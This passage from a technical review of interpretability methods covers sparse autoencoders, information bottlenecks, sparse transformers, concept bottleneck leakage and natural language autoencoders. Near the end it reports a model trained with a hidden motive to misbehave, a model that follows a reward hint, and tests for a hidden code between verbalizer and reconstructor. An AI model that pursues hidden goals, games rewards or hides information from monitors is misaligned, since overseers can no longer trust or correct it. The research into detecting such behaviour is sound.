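High scores can also be misleading because SAEs with partly random weights can score nearly as well as fully trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. On sparse probing with five features, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% behind. According to Chanin, the same study found that random baselines also matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the score or the theory is at fault, but it is reason to distrust small differences on any of these scores.

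### Partial mixtures and missing cases

In the toy model, a feature includes a concept fully or not at all. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE whose single feature could combine two concepts in any proportion. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs, and the second appeared in a fifth of those inputs and nowhere else. Because a fifth is well below half, the best all-or-nothing feature would have been the first concept alone. But the trained feature also pointed partly toward the second concept, about a quarter as much as toward the first. Adding a little of the second concept reduces the average squared error, even though it makes most individual reconstructions slightly wrong.

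Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. The hedging disappeared when the concepts were independent. When they tended to exclude each other, the feature included a negative amount of the second concept. A stronger L1 penalty could prevent hedging between positively correlated concepts, but not when one concept implied the other or when they tended to exclude each other.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones took over, the old features should move along the new features' directions by more than chance. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as the width rose from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached zero. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to represent style sheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost most in that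 direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

Making the SAE wider worsens a different problem, called absorption. An SAE might have a feature for US cities that is inactive for New York and Detroit because the specific features for those two cities have absorbed the general concept. One active feature then represents both the specific city and the general concept. The sparsity limit favors this, as it favors the "red triangle" feature. A person who relied on the general feature would miss some cities without knowing it.

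Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. This encourages the smallest group to learn general concepts, but a small group acts like a narrow SAE and hedges more. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight in training, which improved several scores, but no single weighting can always remove both absorption and hedging.

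### When the sparsity limit is too tight

Even an SAE with a feature for every concept can mix concepts if too few features may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on 50 perpendicular concepts whose occurrences were correlated, with 11 present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, but the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, and in this case they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

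Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too tight, changing the correct dictionary slightly toward mixing reduces its error, so training would move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there. When they loosened the limit during training by raising L0 from 2 to 11, many features stayed wrong, but lowering L0 from 20 to 11 worked. Burgess and colleagues started their β-VAE with a tight limit and then loosened it, so a schedule that helps under an information limit can do harm under a sparsity limit.

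For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Karvonen and colleagues had recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise between different scores, so there is no agreed value. Minimum description length doesn't settle the choice of L0, because it compares SAEs with nearly the same error, and at a fixed width, changing L0 also changes the error.

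### A larger test with known features

Toy models with a few dozen concepts might exaggerate these problems. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, many occur together, and some are nested, as "golden retriever" is within "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow to represent every feature.

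The researchers treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best, and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was in the activations, but the SAEs didn't separate it as well.

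Better reconstruction didn't mean better features. An SAE that chooses its active features one after another had the lowest error but poor F1 scores, while Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed badly. When the researchers increased the correlations between features, reconstruction improved and F1 fell slightly, as one would expect if SAEs exploit correlations by mixing features. These data suit SAEs well, since every true feature is a single direction. Real models may have features that aren't single directions, and nobody knows how strongly real models' features are correlated.

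### Wider dictionaries and different training data

Neither a wider dictionary nor different data clearly removes the problem. In the example with thunder and lightning, a third feature would let the SAE represent each concept separately without error, at an L0 of 0.27. But with a fourth feature, it could instead represent "thunder only", "lightning only", "both" and "chess", also without error, at an L0 of only 0.21. A sparsity limit therefore favors a joint feature even in a dictionary of unlimited width.

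Mencattini and colleagues conclude that in their model, reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data. The example partly supports this. If thunder and lightning occurred together in 2% of the training passages instead of 6%, separate features would give the smaller error, so training would choose them. But on ordinary text, where the two often occur together, the resulting SAE would have an error of 0.08 instead of 0.05. Researchers would also need to know which concepts to separate, although SAEs are supposed to discover concepts without such knowledge. Mencattini and colleagues propose controlling the data as a direction for research and haven't tested it on a language model.

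Another option is to accept a higher loss. Matryoshka SAEs give up some reconstruction accuracy in exchange for better features, and they had the best features in the synthetic test. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out cleaner features at a lower loss than the best mixed code.

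## Large networks trained with a cost on internal information

Researchers can limit information while a network trains, instead of searching the finished network for features. This is the most direct test of the fifth premise, that the argument holds for large models trained on natural data. The experiments below use no concept labels, so any readable features must come from the limit, the network's design and the data.

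### A separate price for each input variable

A single information bottleneck is hard to read because, as Murphy and Bassett (2022) point out in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, the code can be any function of the whole input. They use a distributed information bottleneck instead. Each input variable passes through its own noisy channel before the network can combine it with the others, and training minimizes

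prediction error + β × (sum of the KL divergences of all the channels)

The networks before and after the channels can be as complex as needed. β starts near zero and rises during training, so one run produces a series of models that use less and less information.

In one of their examples, a model used 12 facts about the date, time and weather to predict how many bicycles people rent. When limited to two bits of information about all 12 facts together, it mostly used the hour, distinguishing commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. It also partly distinguished hot from cold. With four bits, it took account of whether it was a working day, distinguished the morning commute from the evening one, and predicted about as well as models that add up a separate effect for each variable.

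The method shows which information the model uses but not how it uses it, and Murphy and Bassett warn that the results are easy to over-interpret. In their later paper *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023), for example, they predicted where a simulated glass was about to rearrange, using 100 measurements of how densely particles were packed around a point. One bit of information gave an accuracy of 71.8%, and twenty bits gave 91.3%. The one bit consisted of fractions of a bit from several measurements, though it could easily be mistaken for the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

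People can read these channels partly because each carries a variable that already has a name, such as the hour, while the channels inside a transformer have no such names.

### Pricing the messages between image patches

Murphy put noisy channels inside a small vision transformer, which cuts each image into 196 patches and has 12 layers with three attention heads each. Patches can exchange information only through attention. The modified network works as follows:

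1. Each head computes an update for every patch, as usual.
2. An encoder turns the update into a noisy code, as in a VAE.
3. A decoder turns the code back into an update, which the layer adds to the patch's residual stream.
4. Training minimizes the classification error plus β times the total KL divergence over all 36 heads and all patches.

The KL divergence is again an upper bound on the information sent. Murphy trained a separate model for each penalty strength on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. If the penalty is high enough, no information passes between patches, and the network averages 196 independent predictions of what the image shows. With no penalty, it behaves much like an ordinary transformer.

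The model without attention classified 69.2% of the test photographs correctly, and the unmodified transformer 78.2%. Sending about one nat for every ten patches, or 20 nats per image, raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. Sending about one nat per patch, or 200 nats per image, added roughly two more, for a total gain of less than half the gap between the two models. Over much of the range, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the information sent, so each further point required multiplying the information rather than adding a fixed amount.

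Raising the information penalty β also deactivated whole heads. Murphy counted a head as active if it sent more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. This resembles the thresholds in reverse water-filling. The active heads also sent little information. At β = 10, 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats. At high β, an active head often used only one or two coordinates of its code, so its message could be a single positive or negative number.

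### What the first head signals

To interpret the only active head at β = 10, Murphy looked at the patches that received its strongest messages. The negative messages seemed to go to patches in a repeated pattern.

Murphy then tested this idea on 1,024 images by copying one randomly chosen patch in each and pasting it into 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image. The chosen patch itself didn't change, so any change in its message had to come from the rest of the image. The message became more negative as the number of copies increased, and the head's attention concentrated on the copies. This head is therefore inspectable in a fairly strong sense, because its stated meaning correctly predicted how it would respond to altered images. One head in the β = 4 model responded similarly, while another showed no such pattern.

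Murphy also trained two more models at β = 10 with different random seeds, and both had a head that seemed to respond to repetition. Murphy compared the heads by measuring how much information their messages shared, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Agreement between the three seeds was high. This is encouraging because alignment in β-VAEs depended heavily on the seed, although a single number leaves less room for variation than a code with many coordinates.

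Agreement was weaker between models trained with different values of β. Some heads at β = 4 and β = 1 carried part of the repetition signal, but the four heads at β = 4 had few close counterparts among the 14 at β = 1. A person therefore can't interpret the simplest model first and then just add the new heads one by one as β decreases. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in β-VAEs, where information about a factor could leave the coordinate that first encoded it.

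Repetition is a statistic of the image, not a known generative factor. Photographs of a brick wall, a lawn and a striped shirt all contain repeated patches, but nobody would call repetition a cause of those photographs. Murphy suggests that the signal comes first because it takes few bits to send and gives each patch useful information about the whole image. That supports the first premise, about which information a limited encoder keeps, but not the second, that this information consists of the generative factors.

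Readability also conflicts with performance. Murphy acknowledges a "wide gap" between the models with a few heads that transmit little information and those that approach full accuracy. As the penalty on information falls, the heads' functions become more varied and harder to interpret one at a time. The experiment doesn't provide a readable account of the model with 36 active heads, which is the kind people would want to use.

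Even the simplest model is only partly readable, because the penalty applies to messages between patches and leaves the MLPs and each patch's own residual stream unrestricted. A model with no messages reaches 69.2% accuracy, so most of the accuracy under a high penalty comes from computations that the limit does not simplify. The repetition head is in the last layer, so its message can only change the vote of the patch that receives it.

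### Limiting the active features in a language model

Several recent language models limit the number of active features or connections instead of the number of nats. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ParityTransformer, in which a bottleneck before every MLP rewrites the token's residual stream as a sum of 48 features chosen from more than 30,000.

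A sparse autoencoder produces a similar code after training. Training a large dictionary inside every layer would take too much memory, so Mack and colleagues fix the feature directions in advance. Some directions are single coordinates of the residual stream. The others have entries of equal size that differ only in sign. The sign of each entry depends on whether a fixed selection of digits from the feature's number, written in binary, contains an even or odd number of ones. This parity check gives the model its name and lets the network compute directions when needed instead of storing them. The directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most about 0.04 in the larger models.

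The network first selects the 16 coordinates with the largest absolute values. Each coordinate has a fixed set of related features, and the network selects 32 more features from these sets. The directions have no meaning at first, so training has to organize the rest of the network around them. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions would lead to interpretable features if the network had to use it sparsely.

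The table shows how much training the ParityTransformer and ordinary dense models in the style of GPT-2 each needed to reach about the same prediction loss.

| Model size | ParityTransformer | Dense model | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | Loss 2.808 after 20 billion tokens | Loss 2.828 after 3 billion | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 billion parameters | Loss 3.158 after 20 billion tokens | Loss 3.135 after 2.1 billion | 9.4 | 1.5 |

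Multiplying the two ratios gives about 8 times as much training compute for the larger model and 14 times as much for the smaller one. Mack and colleagues see no obvious limit to what the design can do. But they compared it with dense models trained on far less text, so the results don't show how it would compare with a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens.

The evidence on readability is mixed. Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model. The ParityTransformer's features scored slightly higher on sparse probing (0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769) and showed almost no absorption of general features by specific ones. They scored lower on automated interpretation (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891). The tests with partly random autoencoders showed that small differences on these benchmarks mean little.

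Tests that change the model's behavior are more informative. In one, the researchers edited features to switch the pronoun the model predicted after phrases such as "The nurse said that". The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on this task and two others, though one of the three had only 17 to 23 usable prompt pairs per run. In another test, the researchers steered generated text toward a topic. On a scale from 0 to 2, the ParityTransformer scored about 0.23 and the dense model 0.18, so both effects were weak. They steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the dense model at only one, the settings that worked best for each.

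The MLP receives only the 48 features, so an explanation of those features and their strengths covers its entire input. No autoencoder added after training can offer this advantage. The attention heads, however, still receive the unrestricted residual stream. When Mack and colleagues tried the bottleneck before attention, the loss was similar but the features were less readable. Murphy's limit instead leaves the MLPs unrestricted.

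It is also a loose limit on information. The choice of which 48 features are active can carry up to about 340 nats per token at each MLP, not counting the features' strengths. By comparison, most patches in Murphy's simplest model received less than half a nat.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide a cleaner test of sparse activity in *Sparse Transformer*, though with a much smaller model. They trained five-layer models on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. In an automated interpretation test of 100 neurons, predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 67% for a dense model of the same width, and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement therefore came from sparsity and not from the extra neurons. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many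 MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss.

### Limiting the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. They also applied a milder limit to activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

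They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average value. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

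A second circuit allowed a stronger test. It decides whether to close one list or two nested ones by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

The prediction's success in the full model is important because the search for circuits can be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but then applied the search to a nonsense task: continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full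 model. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search. They switched off one nonzero weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules reliably held for 15% of the sampled weights in a model by Gao and colleagues. In a pair of models with the same design, they held for 9.6% of weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights more readable, but most still have no short description that works.

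Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognizing particular classes had slightly more nodes than in the original model. These models were much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues and worked on images, so the timing of weight removal may not explain the different result.

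The biggest obstacle for weight-sparse training is the computation it requires. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

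Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

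## Bottlenecks made of labeled concepts or written language

Most of the methods so far rely on training to produce features that people recognize. Researchers can instead choose in advance what the bottleneck is made of, such as named concepts or ordinary written language. People then know what each feature means, provided the bottleneck carries only what its labels or words suggest.

### Concept bottleneck models

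A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. An encoder estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present in the input, and a second network, the head, predicts the answer from those estimates alone. In one common test, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no traits of birds in photographs, and the head chooses among 200 species. A person can read the estimates, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes.

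Training usually minimizes

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Researchers can also train the two networks separately, so that the head learns from the true concept labels.

When both networks train together, a unit may carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which is called leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list of concepts. Training can therefore lead the encoder to store signs of spread in the unit for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change those signs, and the new recommendation would make no medical sense.

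### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues compare what a unit reveals with what the true label would reveal. Let c be a concept's true label, ĉ the unit's value and y the answer. *Concepts-task leakage* (CTL) is the extra information that the unit has about the answer, as a share of the answer's entropy H(y):

CTL = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)

*Interconcept leakage* (ICL) is the extra information that two units have about each other:

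ICL = I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) / √(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂) / √(H(c₁)H(c₂))

Negative values count as zero, and a model's score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

Suppose a doctor refers a patient to a specialist if a mole has an irregular border, an uneven color or both. The two signs are independent, and each is present half the time. The table compares a clean unit for the border with a leaky one.

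| Irregular border | Uneven color | Refer | Clean border unit | Leaky border unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the leaky unit classifies the border correctly every time. But it removes all of the uncertainty about the referral, while the true border label removes only 38%, so the unit's CTL is 0.62. If the color unit is clean, the ICL between the two units is 0.41, because the leaky unit also partly reveals the color.

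A head could use only the leaky unit and recommend a referral whenever its value is above 0.25. Suppose a doctor looks at a mole with a smooth border and uneven color, sees that the border unit's value is 0.4, and corrects it to 0. The recommendation changes from "refer" to "don't refer", although the color is still uneven.

Accuracy scores don't reveal this problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a version of 3DShapes, and both had almost perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced all the estimated concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight test settings, this shortfall correlated with CTL at 0.49 to 0.84 and with ICL at 0.41 to 0.86.

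They identify four main causes of leakage:

- *Weak supervision of the concepts.* A small λ makes it cheap to distort the concepts. Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.
- *Units that can express more than the labels.* If a concept is either present or absent, a unit that can take any value between 0 and 1 has room for other information.
- *Missing concepts.* In 14 of 15 comparisons, models leaked more when the list lacked concepts that the task required.
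- *A head that is too simple.* If the head can't compute the answer from the true concepts, training can make the encoder do part of the work. Leakage was higher in 7 of 9 such comparisons.

Leakage was close to zero in "hard" models, which train the encoder separately and pass on only zeros and ones. Restricting the values may not prevent leakage by itself, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) still reports some leakage, though weaker, with binary concepts. Hard models also become less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete.

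Concept embedding models instead give each concept a whole vector. On the bird photographs, they were about as accurate with 90% of the concepts removed, so they can't be relying mainly on the listed concepts to recognize birds.

### A bottleneck in name only

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models have no real bottleneck, because training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. In information-theoretic terms, the unit is sufficient for the concept but not minimal.

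The proposed remedy is an information bottleneck penalty on any information a unit carries beyond its concept. The leaky border unit carries 1.04 nats, of which 0.69 are about the border. The penalty would apply to the other 0.35, which reveal the color of moles with smooth borders.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that penalties of this kind gave higher accuracy on both concepts and answers, along with much less leakage, even with many concepts removed. The evidence on leakage is weaker than it looks because it relies on two older measures, the oracle and niche impurity scores. Parisini and colleagues found that both give clearly nonzero values for hard models, which should have no leakage. The oracle score also varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model, and it can't detect concepts-task leakage, which was usually the more important kind.

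### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

A list of a hundred concepts is far too short for a general language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) compiled a list of 33,732 concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to use it.

To make the list, they had another language model attach short tags to 44 million passages. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags by similarity, discarded incoherent groups, and had the language model name the rest. After merging near-duplicates, they trained a smaller model to label the concepts in about 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

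Because a language model wrote the names, the researchers checked them with people. Nine participants saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, without seeing the concept's name. In 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% they called the words incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated how well different names fit the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

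The names therefore seem at least as good as human ones, though the ratings covered only about one concept in a thousand. The study compared names with words in the training text, so it doesn't show that Steerling's units match their names.

### Three paths to the output

Steerling has a single concept layer, placed after the last layer of the transformer. It splits the model's final vector h for each token into three parts:

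h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The first part is a sum of the named concepts' learned directions, each weighted by how active its concept is. The second part does the same for about 100,000 more, unlabeled concepts. The third part, the residual, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

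The three parts always add up to h, so the split doesn't remove any information. It is up to training to move information into the named part, and four losses share that work:

- The *language modeling loss* measures errors in predicting tokens. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.
- The *concept loss* checks whether the right named concepts are active. The labels apply to whole passages, so a concept needs to be active for only one of the masked tokens in a passage.
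- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed part to match what is left of h after subtracting the concepts in the true labels.
- The *independence loss* penalizes linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

Training also drops the residual at random, so the model can't rely on it too much. To discourage leakage, Madsen and colleagues at first replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the true labels, then phased out the replacement.

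### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents, which measure how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The loss in fact fell slightly faster with the concept layer. For next-token models, the exponent was −0.070 with the layer and −0.060 without it. The true difference is probably less favorable, because the concept layer made the starting point look worse. It held about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with about 4% in Steerling.

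On seven benchmarks, Steerling's base model averaged 51.6%, about 10% below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling was ahead of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but well behind OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3%. These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of five peers.

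Four measures of interpretability improved as compute grew:

- how accurately the model detects concepts
- how independent the named and unnamed parts are
- how much of the output comes from concepts instead of the residual
- how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name, as rated by a language model

Madsen and colleagues defined these measures themselves. The first two are also training losses, and the reconstruction loss targets the third. Improvement on those three shows that larger models got better at what they were trained to do, which is useful but unsurprising. The fourth is more informative because no loss in these experiments directly optimized it.

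Despite the trend across models, improvement within a single run wasn't steady. In the last third of Steerling's main training run, the named and unnamed parts became much more entangled. A further stage of training reduced the independence loss to 1.55, but instruction training then raised it to 2.86.

### How much bypasses the named concepts

By the third measure, the residual accounts for about 12% of the base model's output and 11% after instruction training. The remaining 88% or 89% includes the unnamed concepts, which could in principle account for most of it, so it doesn't measure how much of the output people can read from labels.

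The measure can also understate the residual's role because it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share would be 10/11, or 91%, even though their contributions cancel out and the residual determines the total.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, which raises the measure to 100% by definition, but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model with this kind of design can rely so heavily on its unlabeled channels that it becomes equivalent to one without concept labels.

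Steerling's concept activations may also leak information beyond their labels, because they can take any value between 0 and 1, while the labels only record whether a concept is present. None of the four measures compares the information in an activation with the information in its label. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a unit named "sports" might also encode gender.

Changing the concepts affects what the model writes. In a test with 72 concepts, the researchers added a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2. After the main training run, adding the direction brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Extra training on such changes raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.25 and the writing score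 from 0.97 to 1.06.

The concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. It shows which concepts raise a token's score, but not how the transformer computed those concepts. The ParityTransformer, by contrast, restricts the input to every MLP.

### Passing an activation through a written description

A fixed list can't describe everything, and free text is more flexible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use text as the code of an autoencoder. The method comes from the AI company Anthropic and applies to a language model that has already been trained. It uses two more copies of that model, a verbalizer that turns activations into text and a reconstructor that turns text back into activations. Each training step works as follows:

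1. The researchers take an activation vector from the original model's residual stream.
2. The verbalizer receives the vector in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vector closer to the original.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer, making descriptions more likely if they led to a small error.

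This loop doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true. In early experiments that started from unmodified copies, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each activation, Opus read the text up to that point and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about". The descriptions are readable largely because of this initial training, though a penalty during reinforcement learning also helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the summaries inevitably introduce unknown biases.

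The share of variance explained measures reconstruction quality, where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means a perfect copy. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so even the best descriptions leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

### Checks against other methods

The researchers checked some descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which the model later used as its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some endings were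 odd.

A second edit is stronger evidence because the edited text didn't contain the desired output. A prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt.

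Results from other methods were generally consistent with the descriptions. Features from sparse autoencoders supported most of the descriptions' claims, but those features are often broader than the claims, so the comparison is imprecise. In one case, an early version of Opus sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found some in which only the question had been translated into English.

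Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a more demanding test, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders' descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive.

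### Invented details and hidden information

The descriptions contain many false statements. In the rabbit example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred across neighboring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined.

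People can read the prompt to check a description's claims about it, but they can't check claims about what the model is computing this way. The verbalizer might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend treating descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods.

Text can also carry information that readers don't see. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens could carry about 5,800 nats, so the length limit leaves plenty of room for a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes should have made reconstruction much worse if the information were hidden in the exact wording or order. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and this loss didn't grow during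 training.

These tests would miss a code based on which statements the verbalizer makes. If it mentioned a white jacket whenever an activation had some unrelated property, a French translation would still mention the jacket. False statements do seem to carry some information. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones, though less than deleting true ones. Reconstruction also got substantially worse when the researchers rewrote descriptions to remove contradictions. They expected this because the rewriting removes information, but it means that the reconstructor was using details a careful reader would reject. For example, it could still use the false Korean source as evidence that the topic was Korean history. This resembles leakage, because the words carry information that differs from their literal meaning.

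Unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, the descriptions play no part in the original model's computation, so they can leave out information that the model uses. They would most easily leave out information that accounts for little of the activation's variance.

### What labels and language add

A limit on nats can't specify what a unit should represent. A border unit capped at 0.69 nats could just as well record the color, or use 0.56 nats to record the referral decision itself. Labels rule out these alternatives by supplying the outside information that, according to the impossibility theorem, unlabeled data can't provide. They can also keep a detail that hardly affects reconstruction, such as a small warning light, as long as someone knew to label it.

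Language provides something similar without a fixed list, because the verbalizer and reconstructor start from a model that already uses words much as people do. This makes the descriptions readable, but they can still be false, since the training objective only rewards reconstruction.

Labels don't limit how much information a unit carries beyond its labeled concept. An information penalty can, but it needs the labels to determine which information is excess, so the two are more useful together, at least when people can list the concepts in advance. In Steerling, anything missing from the list can still reach the output through the unnamed concepts and the residual.
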